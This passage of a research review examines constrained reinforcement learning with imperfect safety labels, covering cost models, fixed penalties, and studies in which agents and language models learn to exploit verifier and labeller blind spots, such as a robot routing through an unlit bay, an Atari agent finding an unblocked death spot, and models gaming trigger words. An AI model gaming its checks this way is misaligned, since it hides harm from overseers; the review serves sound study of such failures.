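A larger δ lowers both cost and return. At δ = 2, the policy is overly conservative and leaves 18% of its cost budget unused on Goal, even though the cost model at that setting is the most accurate of the four. The distance to the true cost distribution is smallest at δ = 1 on both tasks.

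An operator who doesn't know the true costs could not produce this table. The method adjusts δ during training by comparing the share of episodes that score above zero with the share that annotators label unsafe. This comparison detects a misplaced zero point, but not an error in how severe the worst episodes are. In the ten-episode example, both shares are 20% whether the bad episodes have 30 collisions or 100.

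The adjustment comes with a few new labels on the current policy's episodes, and together they help. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on data collected beforehand, the true cost ended slightly over budget, at 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push. These data were unusually favourable because they came from an agent trained on the true cost.

A simpler remedy is to train the Bradley–Terry model against a stricter limit. Li and colleagues tried limits of 18, 15 and 10 on Goal. The true cost fell, but the trade-off between reward and safety was worse than with the dead zone. Choosing the stricter limit also requires knowing how much the model underestimates the cost.

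### Why labels on whole episodes exaggerate the cost

RLSF starts from yes-or-no labels on segments of an episode, which can range from one step to the whole episode. The evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, so the method has to infer which steps were unsafe.

The obvious approach is to predict the probability that each step is safe, multiply the probabilities, and compare the product with the segment's label. For long segments, the product is so close to zero that training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore simplify the problem:

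1. Every step receives the label of its segment.
2. A classifier learns to predict these labels from single steps. Its best possible estimate of the probability that a step is safe is the share of the step's appearances that are in safe segments.
3. A step costs 1 if that share is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

An unsafe step can appear only in unsafe segments, so the method always assigns it a cost of 1. A safe step also gets a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. With enough data on every step, the method's only errors are therefore false alarms. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy's learned cost is never lower than its true cost, so any policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost.

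There can be many false alarms. Suppose an evaluator labels each of the delivery robot's trips as a whole, and 60% of the trips in the data include a collision. Every trip begins with the robot leaving the depot. That step is harmless, but 60% of its appearances are in unsafe trips, so its cost is 1. The same applies to any other step that is equally common in safe and unsafe trips.

This makes whole-episode labels poorly suited to a budget that allows many hazards. If a policy may have 20 collisions per episode, even a policy exactly on budget will rarely produce an episode with none, so almost every label will be "unsafe". With a budget of zero, a policy that complies produces only safe episodes, and their labels gradually show which steps are harmless. Chirra and colleagues used whole-episode labels on seven tasks with a budget of zero. On one running task, the policy broke the speed limit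 on 0.06% of steps and earned a return of 2,113, against 2,787 for the best run with the true cost.

For Goal and Push, they labelled every step separately, which removes the bias. With a budget of 40 on Goal, the robot had a true cost of 35.1 and a return of 24.7, close to the 26.2 of the best run with true costs. On Push, the return was 2.7, compared with 6.0 for the best such run. Li and colleagues used labels on whole episodes, so RLSF's poor results in their comparison are mainly evidence about that form of feedback. But labelling every step takes more labels than human annotators could supply. The Goal runs used about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps, or almost eight million labels, which came from a script.

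More training does not necessarily correct an overestimate. If the cost model wrongly marks an area as dangerous, the policy avoids it and collects no evidence to the contrary. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as a reason why discarding older feedback made their policies too cautious. They also raised the budget to offset the bias, which improved the return on the task they tested. But the safety guarantee then holds only if the increase is no larger than the bias, and the operator does not know how large the bias is.

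### Should a cost model learn from comparisons at all?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that it should not. They trained a classifier on 2,500 prompts and answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and used its output, a number between 0 and 1, as the cost. They also replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

Their theoretical objection is that comparisons outnumber labels. Five answers to a prompt have five safety labels but form ten pairs. In their example, two answers are safe, and the safer one scores −0.9. With twice as many comparisons as labels, training the cost model to rank the other answer as worse raises that answer's score to +0.1, so the model classifies a safe answer as harmful.

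Safe RLHF's loss is a good answer to this objection because it includes both safety labels every time it uses a pair, so comparisons cannot outnumber labels however many answers there are. With that count, the score of the second answer settles where σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), which gives C = −0.45. This is safely below zero, as it would be for any negative score of the safer answer. Another example in the paper assigns a loss of 12.2 to a pair that the cost model has scored correctly, but it reverses Safe RLHF's notation, in which the first answer of a pair is the more harmful one. In the right order, the loss is about 0.44.

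The empirical objection is stronger. Pandit and colleagues gave both cost models the same 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF language model. The Safe RLHF cost model scored 94 of them as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 86. The new classifier scored 786 as safe, and reviewers agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model therefore flagged as unsafe at least 628 answers that reviewers considered safe, or at least 88% of all such answers. One of these answers declined to explain lock-picking and recommended a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to alarming words.

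Checking only the answers marked safe would have missed this difference, because reviewers agreed with both models about 91% of the time on those. The counts also imply that the new classifier missed at least a quarter of the harmful answers. They don't show whether the Safe RLHF model ranks these answers badly or only has its zero in the wrong place for unfamiliar prompts. If the zero is misplaced, moving the model's threshold would fix it without giving up comparisons.

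A calibrated classifier suits a budget because its average score equals the share of harmful answers, so a 5% limit on the average score allows at most 5% of answers to be harmful. Calibration depends on the mix of training examples, however. Suppose half of the training examples are harmful but only 5% of the answers in use are. A score of 0.2 then corresponds to a true probability of about 1.3%, and the average score greatly overstates the share of harmful answers. This calculation assumes that harmful answers look the same in training and in use, and that harmless ones do too.

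However, a number between 0 and 1 barely distinguishes between very harmful answers. Dai and colleagues had already tried using a safety classifier's raw output, before conversion to a probability, as the cost, and this reduced harm much less than their combined model did. They conclude that the policy can learn which way to improve from comparisons, but that labels are needed to adjust λ.

### A fixed penalty above the budget

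The penalty used by Pandit and colleagues applies only to the excess over the budget. The policy maximises

J_R − λ · max(0, J_C − d)

with λ fixed. For the original delivery robot, a λ of 3 gives exactly the right result. Above the budget, each additional collision costs more than the 2.5 it earns, and below the budget collisions are free, so the robot settles at five per hundred trips. An ordinary penalty of 3 on every collision would keep it on the quiet route.

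They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they range from −R to R, λ must be at least 2R/ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires λ to be at least 100. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate value by experiment. At λ = 30, their cost model scored every answer as safe, but many answers became much less helpful.

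The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, not actual harm, so "certifiable" does not mean protected against a cost model with the wrong level. A fixed λ can even worsen the effects of label errors. With the camera that misses 40% of collisions, a λ of 3 is too weak, as it is for an ordinary fixed penalty, and the robot takes the corridor on every trip. Its logged rate is then 6%, which is over the limit even by its own labels. An adaptive multiplier would at least keep the logged rate within the limit.

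Dai and colleagues report that adapting λ worked better than any of the seven fixed weights they tried. But those weights applied to the whole cost, not just the excess, so the result is not direct evidence against the newer penalty. People judged the answers from Pandit and colleagues' model less harmful on 677 of 1,172 prompts and those from Safe RLHF less harmful on 455, with 40 ties. Pandit and colleagues used both a new cost model and a new penalty, so the comparison cannot show which of the two made the difference.

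## Does training seek out the hazards that the labeller misses?

Training can push the agent towards hazards that the labeller misses, if those hazards bring reward and the agent finds them. The penalty depends on the labels, so the agent can earn reward from a missed hazard without being penalised or using any of its budget.

### The cost that the budget leaves out

Missed hazards count towards the true cost but not the labelled cost, and false alarms do the opposite. Averaged over the policy's own behaviour:

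true cost = labelled cost + missed-hazard cost − false-alarm cost

A policy π has a missed-hazard cost M(π) and a false-alarm cost F(π). If its labelled cost equals the budget d, its true cost is d + M(π) − F(π). When M(π) is larger than F(π), the true cost exceeds the budget even though the labelled cost satisfies the constraint.

Substituting the identity into the Lagrangian shows what training with wrong labels rewards:

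J_R − λ(J̃_C − d) = J_R − λ(J_C − d) + λM − λF

The first part of the right-hand side is the correct objective. The rest is a bonus of λ for every missed hazard and a penalty of λ for every false alarm. With fixed-rate errors, the labeller misses the same share of hazards everywhere, so the bonus only reduces the penalty for every hazard by the same proportion. With behaviour-dependent errors, the policy can collect more of the bonus by moving to places where the labeller misses a larger share of hazards, and the bonus grows with λ.

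*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of hidden harm. A simulated robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor registers both as clean. Trained on the sensor reading, the robot covered two of the four pieces of dirt and delivered none. With a fixed penalty of 2 for each covered piece, it covered none and delivered two. But this penalty relied on a cost signal that recorded every use of the rug, which a labeller with a blind spot cannot supply. The robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and it always trained on the same floor plan.

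### A third route for the delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot can also cut through an unlit loading bay, where its camera records only 2 of every 20 collisions.

| Route | Extra reward per trip | True collisions per 100 trips | Logged collisions per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet route | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Corridor | 0.20 | 10 | 10 |
| Loading bay | 0.15 | 20 | 2 |

With correct labels, the robot would never use the bay, which earns less than the corridor and causes twice as many collisions. With the logged collisions, the bay looks as safe as the quiet route and earns more, so the robot stops using the quiet route and chooses between the corridor and the bay. The corridor earns 0.05 more but has 8 more logged collisions per hundred trips, so the robot prefers the bay once λ exceeds 0.05/0.08 = 0.625.

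| Budget | Share of trips through the bay | Logged collision rate | True collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 7% | 37.5% | 7% | 13.75% |
| 5% | 62.5% | 5% | 16.25% |
| 3% | 87.5% | 3% | 18.75% |

The robot meets every budget in the log, and each percentage point that the operator takes off the budget adds 1.25 points to the true collision rate. A fixed penalty has the same effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 per logged collision moves every trip from the corridor to the bay, which cuts the logged rate from 10% to 2% and doubles the true rate from 10% to 20%. (If the bay earned more than the corridor, the robot would use it from the start. The logged rate would be 2%, and λ would stay at zero under any of these budgets.)

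At a budget of 5%, the robot stays out of the bay as long as the camera records more than 8 of the 20 collisions there. Just below 8, the robot splits its trips equally between the bay and the quiet route, and the true collision rate jumps from 5% to about 11%. A small drop in the camera's detection rate can therefore have no effect or a large one, depending on whether it crosses this threshold.

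### Why an early audit understates the miss rate

An operator who audits the camera early in training would find little wrong. Suppose the robot still takes the quiet route on 49% of trips, the corridor on 49% and the bay on 2%. It has 6.28 collisions per hundred trips, of which the camera misses 0.36, or about 6%. The formula for fixed-rate errors gives an effective budget of 5.3%, which looks harmless.

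After training with a budget of 5%, the robot has 16.25 collisions per hundred trips, and the camera misses 11.25 of them, or 69%. The camera still misses 90% of collisions in the bay and none elsewhere, but its overall miss rate depends on where the robot goes.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, also warns that training shifts behaviour towards the region where the verifier is wrong. A correction therefore stops holding after the next round of training, so audits have to be repeated. The survey recommends scoring the robot's behaviour with both the verifier used in training and a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. A policy that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier would fail the second test.

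An early audit is more useful if it includes cases that the policy does not yet produce. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested several deliberately degraded verifiers on constructed cases and then trained a four-billion-parameter language model against each one. The direction of a verifier's errors, together with its selection error on the constructed cases, predicted which of four patterns training would follow. The equivalent for the loading bay would be to send the robot through it on purpose and count the collisions.

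### An agent that found a gap in human labels

In the closest experiment with hazard labels, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (*Trial without Error*, 2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and block every action that would cause a "catastrophe". A classifier trained on those decisions then took over, blocking the actions it labelled catastrophic and penalising the agent for attempting them.

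In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents have an incentive to do this because a well-timed death lets them replay part of the level and score more points than they would on the next one. At first the classifier kept deaths rare. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer. The classifier did not block this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

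Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They did not separate the effect of the corrections from that of retraining, but the size of the drop suggests that a few wrong labels had a large effect. The death rate had also spiked several times before the agent found the corner. Reward was lower during those spikes, and the agent did not keep repeating the behaviour behind them. The lasting problem came from a missed hazard that raised the agent's reward.

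This system used a blocker and a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier, but the agent had the same incentive to find hazards that the classifier missed, because it kept the reward from them.

### A similar pull with correct labels

Constrained reinforcement learning has a milder version of this problem even when every label is right. The cost critic makes errors, and a policy that minimises estimated cost tends to pick actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two routes both have a true collision rate of 10%, and the critic independently estimates each at 8% or 12% with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the policy picks the route with the lower estimate, and that estimate averages 9%.

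*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently underestimated costs in both the PID Lagrangian method and CPO, an algorithm that limits each policy update directly. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction in SAC-Lagrangian, which also learns from data collected by older policies.

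When the labels are correct, the critic can correct an underestimate, because each visit to the underestimated route adds evidence of its real cost. If the labeller misses the collisions there, further visits only add data that supports the low estimate. This problem differs from the underestimated average costs of cost models trained on comparisons, which can occur without any change in the policy.

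### Random and systematic verifier errors

Most of the controlled evidence on behaviour-dependent errors comes from language models that earn reward when a verifier accepts their answers. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing a hazard, and rejecting a right answer corresponds to a false alarm. The papers call accepting a wrong answer a false positive, whereas missing a hazard is a false negative.

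*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of several decimal numbers. Some verifiers flipped their verdicts at random, while others made errors that followed a rule, such as accepting any answer that contained the word "python". Training lasted 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 problems per step. The table shows the average share of correct attempts on 500 new problems.

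| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |

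A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random harmed training far less than one that accepted only near misses. By about step 50, the models trained with the second verifier had learned to produce near misses, and it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the models had little to learn from.

The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses only on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. Models trained with the trigger word "Certainly" put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, whereas those trained with "python" wrote imitation code and then gave an arbitrary number.

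Systematic wrong rejections were much less harmful, because the models learned to avoid them. One verifier rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task. A robot could similarly avoid a ramp that triggers false collision reports, although this would be harmful if the other route were more dangerous.

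### Errors that did not spread

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied errors already present in a widely used set of programming tasks. Its hypotheses and main analyses were preregistered (fixed before the results were known). Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters were trained on 250 tasks, in one version with the original tests (about three per task) and in another with about 105 extra tests per task. Each version was run five times for 400 steps.

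For the Qwen model, the weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. An audit of all 2,821 such programs found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests or time limits.

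Runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth either. The test was sensitive enough for this to be convincing for one model, but for the other it could easily have missed a rise of four points. The untrained models already made most of the mistakes seen during training, so in this study an audit before training was a good guide to which tasks would have the most wrongly accepted programs. The researchers drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model, and the share wrongly accepted on each task had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share during training.

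The difference may arise because each weak test accepts different wrong programs, whereas "python" works on every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this factor with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared it. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all the problems shared one, the share after training averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. Under GRPO, the shared error rose by 66 percentage points.

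The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so it becomes more likely to give a particular wrong answer each time that answer is marked correct on one problem, and less likely each time it is marked wrong on another. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave every problem its own copy of the model, it no longer mattered whether problems accepted the same wrong answer. At high learning rates, however, even isolated errors grew. They suggest the same explanation may hold for larger models, which they did not test. If it also holds for hazards, a camera that fails in all dark places is more dangerous than one with the same number of unrelated failures.

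### When wrong acceptances take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for growth. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make right, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. For a verifier that never rejects a right answer, q grows exactly when

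(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones favour wrongly accepted answers even more. It can also be negative, which limits errors. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because wrong answers contribute more to the training signal as they become more common. Growth in q can therefore cause further growth. In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout when q started at 10%, improved and then declined when it started at 30%, and declined throughout when it started at 50%.

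Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The conditions strongly favoured this result because the model had first learned from examples, 30% of which copied the error.

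The training record alone provably cannot show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. Suppose every accepted answer is right in one world and some are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same verdicts in both. Training then produces the same answers, rewards and parameters in both worlds, so no analysis of the record can tell them apart, and more data from the same verifier does not help.

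### What carries over to cost labels

The proof applies directly to a constraint. If two worlds have the same rewards and cost labels, λ follows the same path in both, whether or not the trips labelled safe were safe. The proof assumes that missed hazards have no other observable effects, but this is less likely to be true for a physical robot. A collision in the loading bay might dent the robot or delay it, and an operator who checks repair bills could notice the damage.

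The results of the language-model experiments transfer less directly, because those experiments study corrupted rewards and none uses a multiplier. A wrongly accepted answer earns the full reward by itself, whereas a missed hazard only avoids a penalty of λ, so the agent needs some other reason to take the risk. When λ is zero, label errors give the agent no incentive to seek out missed hazards.

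Training also stalls differently. A language model stops learning when the verifier accepts everything, because all answers then earn the same reward. In constrained training, actions still earn different task rewards once the labelled cost is within budget, so the agent can keep looking for hazards that raise its reward. The multiplier λ also adjusts during training, so if the robot used only the loading bay, its logged rate would be 2%, λ would fall, and some trips would return to the corridor. The language-model figures show that a policy can learn to exploit what a verifier misses, but they are not enough to predict how far a constrained policy would exceed its budget.

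### Hazards that exert no pull

The robot has no incentive to seek out a missed hazard if doing so brings too little reward. Suppose the loading bay earned 0.1 less per trip than the quiet route and the camera missed every collision there. At a budget of 5%, λ settles at 2.5, so the quiet route's two logged collisions per hundred trips incur a penalty of only 0.05 per trip. Switching to the bay would avoid that penalty but lose twice as much reward, so the robot would stay out of the bay and the true collision rate would settle at the intended 5%, despite the severe fault in the labeller.

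An agent also has to come across the hazard before it can learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* gives several examples. One verifier wrongly accepted answers containing "python", but this had no effect because the instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word during training. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain length range, most runs exploited the error only partly because the range was hard to hit. Trigger phrases that were rare at first and appeared mainly in wrong answers became rarer still. For instance, "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of the original answers, and training with it as the trigger still reached 89% accuracy, whereas accuracy fell to 2% with "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8%.

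Hazards that the labeller misses only some of the time are also harder to exploit. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models no longer learned to produce them. Similarly, the robot ignores the bay when the camera records enough of its collisions there.

Exploration involves luck, so a safe run does not prove that the hazard is out of reach. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs with the same faulty judge, and 88% of the answers the judge wrongly accepted were empty. Demonstrations can also show a model an exploit it might not have found alone. In another experiment they review, six models first learned from examples of which only 1.2% exploited the verifier, and two of the six began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Similarly, recordings of a human driver occasionally cutting through the loading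 bay could show the robot that route.

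## How much label error have trained policies tolerated?

Very few experiments flip safety labels on purpose, train a policy on them and then measure its true cost. The most informative one tests TraCeS, a method from Low and colleagues that learns a cost for each step from approvals and rejections. Average costs stayed within the limit on three of four tasks with up to 10% of the labels wrong, but exceeded it on three of the four with 20% wrong. At 20%, some individual policies went far over the limit.

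### Why TraCeS can become stricter

The operator wants p̂, the estimated probability that an episode is acceptable, to average at least 0.9. TraCeS instead limits the average of −log p̂ to 0.105 (−log 0.9), because PPO-Lagrangian needs a cost that adds up over steps. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log p̂ is never smaller than −log of the average p̂, so a policy that meets the second limit also meets the first. The difference between the two quantities, the Jensen gap, acts as a safety margin that grows as the predictions spread out. In these invented examples, p̂ always averages 0.9:

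| Predictions | Average of −log p̂ (limit 0.105) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 for every episode | 0.105 |
| 0.99 for half, 0.81 for half | 0.110 |
| 0.99 for nine in ten, 0.09 for one in ten | 0.250 |

Low and colleagues prove that the gap is at most Var(p̂)/(2ε²), where ε is the lowest possible p̂. They describe this as a worst-case bound. It is not very informative for long episodes, because TraCeS only requires each step's log factor to be at least −7, so ε can be as small as e⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ over 1,000 steps.

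They expect wrong labels to make p̂ more variable, which would widen the gap and make the policy more cautious. A simpler reason to expect caution is that when a share r of the labels is flipped, an estimator that fits them well gives even a clearly acceptable episode a p̂ of only 1 − r. The episode's cost is then −log(1 − r), which is about half the limit at r = 5%, the whole limit at 10% and more than twice the limit at 20%. False alarms therefore use up the budget much as they do in an ordinary constraint.

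The same estimator gives unacceptable episodes a p̂ of r instead of nearly zero, so its predictions become less spread out. An estimator with little data may fit badly enough to make them more spread out instead, but Low and colleagues do not report the variance of p̂ in their noise test. The Jensen gap also does not reliably protect the policy when p̂ is too high for dangerous episodes.

### Flipping up to a fifth of the labels

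The noise test used four simulated robots and 1,000 labelled episodes per run. Every 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task, the simulator labelled whether the episode's total cost was still within a limit of 25, which the agent never saw. Low and colleagues flipped a share of these labels before and during policy training. The table gives averages over eight runs and the standard deviation of the cost across those runs.

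| Task | Measure | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Reward | 2,522 | 2,607 | 2,293 | 2,346 |
| | Cost | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| | Standard deviation of cost | 4.7 | 7.8 | 14.1 | 18.9 |
| Hopper | Reward | 1,426 | 1,344 | 1,373 | 1,310 |
| | Cost | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| | Standard deviation of cost | 4.7 | 20.6 | 29.2 | 55.2 |
| AntRun | Reward | 494 | 469 | 364 | 310 |
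| | Cost | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| | Standard deviation of cost | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 15.0 |
| CarRun | Reward | 566 | 544 | 532 | 457 |
| | Cost | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |
| | Standard deviation of cost | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 35.7 |

AntRun lost 37% of its reward at the highest noise level, while its cost stayed near the limit. Low and colleagues attribute such losses to caution. This fits the results at 10% noise, where AntRun and CarRun both had lower costs than with correct labels. At 20% noise, both robots earned less reward and had higher costs, so caution can't fully explain the losses. The estimator was probably also penalising the wrong actions.

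On Hopper, TraCeS's average cost was 36% over the limit when 5% of the labels were wrong, 9% over at 10% and almost twice the limit at 20%. These results don't support Low and colleagues' conclusion that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise, with costs near or below the limit on all four tasks when up to 10% of the labels are wrong.

Hopper is difficult even with correct labels, though. PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true cost, averaged a cost of 29.1. TraCeS averaged 31.1 when it randomly chose which episodes to have labelled, instead of choosing those with the most uncertain predictions. Some of Hopper's excess cost may therefore have causes other than the flipped labels.

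### The worst of eight runs

The clearest effect of the flipped labels was to make results less predictable. From no noise to 20% noise, the standard deviation of the cost rose about fourfold on Ant and AntRun, sevenfold on CarRun and twelvefold on Hopper.

Because costs cannot be negative, the mean and standard deviation set a lower bound on the worst run's cost. The highest of several non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares divided by their sum. At 20% noise, the worst of the eight policies on each task therefore had an average cost of at least 33 on AntRun, 35 on Ant, 68 on CarRun and 103 on Hopper. Ant's overall average of 17.2 was below the limit, but at least one of its policies was well over it. With correct labels, the same calculation does not imply any violations. This spread matters more than the average to an operator who trains and deploys a single policy.

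The evaluation also used a different standard from the training. TraCeS trains policies to keep at least 90% of episodes within a cost of 25, whereas the table reports the average cost. A policy could meet the first standard and fail the second if a few of its episodes were very costly.

### Flipped comparisons

Li and colleagues tested their dead-zone cost model, which learns from comparisons, by flipping up to 30% of the preference labels. They measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions, which reflects how far one distribution's values would have to move to match the other's.

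| Labels flipped | Goal: dead zone | Goal: Bradley–Terry | Blocked road: dead zone | Blocked road: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On the Goal navigation task, the dead zone helped when up to 10% of the labels were flipped but gave no advantage at 30%. At 30%, both models were further from the true costs than RLSF had been with correct labels (68.1), and RLSF's policy had earned only a quarter of the available return.

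Flipped labels make it harder to learn how bad the worst episodes are. If one group of episodes is always worse than another, a Bradley–Terry model trained on correct labels can move their scores as far apart as training allows. With 30% of the comparisons flipped, the worse group is labeled worse only 70% of the time, and the best-fitting difference in scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

In the driving task, where a car has to get past a blocked road, the distance rose by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 4.9 on Goal. Li and colleagues attribute this to the structure of highway driving, where lane lines and minimum distances to other vehicles define safety clearly and restrict the possible costs. A robot on an open plane has fewer such restrictions. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot confirm it.

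The distance is also a poor substitute for testing a policy. With correct labels, the two models were almost equally far from the true costs in the driving task, but the policy trained with the dead zone stayed within the limit while the one trained with the Bradley–Terry model exceeded it. Li and colleagues do not report policy costs under flipped labels and acknowledge that their method assumes error-free feedback.

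*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* reports violation rates. In a driving simulator, it flipped the labels of 20% of recorded episodes and kept the budget chosen with correct labels, so that retuning the budget could not compensate for the errors. In another test, it shifted the recorded time of each violation by up to 15 steps. The proposed method's violation rates changed less than those of two comparison methods, possibly because it spreads each label over many steps and so smooths out errors.

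### An asymmetric grid that cannot show asymmetry

The closest thing to a full grid of unequal error rates comes from an experiment on reward errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to write short Python programs. They varied two error rates from 5% to 50% each: the share of failed tests marked as passed, which corresponds to missed hazards, and the share of passed tests marked as failed, which corresponds to false alarms.

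The table compares settings that swap the two rates. Each score is the best average test percentage on 90 validation problems during training. Training without errors reached 90.0%.

| Higher and lower error rate | Higher rate applies to passed tests | Higher rate applies to failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 5% | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| 50% and 5% | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| 50% and 15% | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| 50% and 30% | 88.8 | 86.4 |

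Someone who looked only at the second row might conclude that accepting bad programs does more harm than rejecting good ones. But Plesner and colleagues show that their design cannot separate the two. For each group of 16 programs, the verifier made two random decisions:

1. With probability a, it marked every passed test as failed.
2. With probability b, it marked every failed test as passed.

If only one of these happened, all 16 programs received the same reward and the model learned nothing about which was better. If both happened, the ranking reversed. The probability of a correct ranking is (1 − a)(1 − b), and that of a reversed one is ab. Swapping a and b changes neither. (A penalty for badly formatted answers makes a negligible difference.)

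The differences between the two columns, which reach 2.6 points, are therefore almost entirely due to chance. They indicate how unreliable a single run is, and every setting in the grid had essentially one run.

The main experiment, which used equal error rates and three to six runs per setting, gives stronger evidence. When the verifier reversed all test results for 20% of groups, the score late in training was 0.6 points lower than without errors, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 higher. The score was 2.0 points lower at 30% and 8.4 points lower at 40%. The pattern of errors also mattered. At a 10% error rate, reversing the results of individual programs gave a best score of 86.4, compared with 89.1 for reversing those of whole groups.

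"Good enough" applies only to rewards here. If 5% of collisions were labeled as safe and 5% of non-collisions were labeled as collisions, a collision budget of 5% would allow no true collisions.

### Can more computation make up for wrong labels?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) also corrupted rewards in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper. They trained two small language models on school mathematics problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts independently, with 36 combinations of error rates. They varied computation by having the model write 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem, and ran each setting once.

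More answers improved accuracy at every noise level but did not close the gap to a perfect verifier. In the equation that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the larger model's results, doubling the number of answers raises accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Two error rates of 40% lower accuracy by about 18 points, so by that equation it would take roughly 36 times as many answers to make up the loss, which is far beyond the range they tested.

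Extra computation sometimes compensated for label errors when the number of answers varied more widely, from 4 to 64. The larger model did better with 64 answers and 30% errors of both kinds than with 4 answers and no errors. But the operator would have to generate 16 times as many answers, and could have used the same computation to train with better labels.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues present the remaining gap as a practical limit on Rad and colleagues' theory that errors slow learning without changing its result. However, Mitsuhashi's team also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and the theory predicts a gap when such a penalty is used.

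They also conclude that rejecting right answers always hurts and does more harm than accepting wrong ones, but their equation gives little support for this. It predicts that accepting 30% of wrong answers gains 8.5 points over a perfect verifier, and that rejecting 27% of right answers gains 7.9 points. Large losses appear only when both error rates are high. Each setting was run only once, so even the predicted gains may be due to chance.

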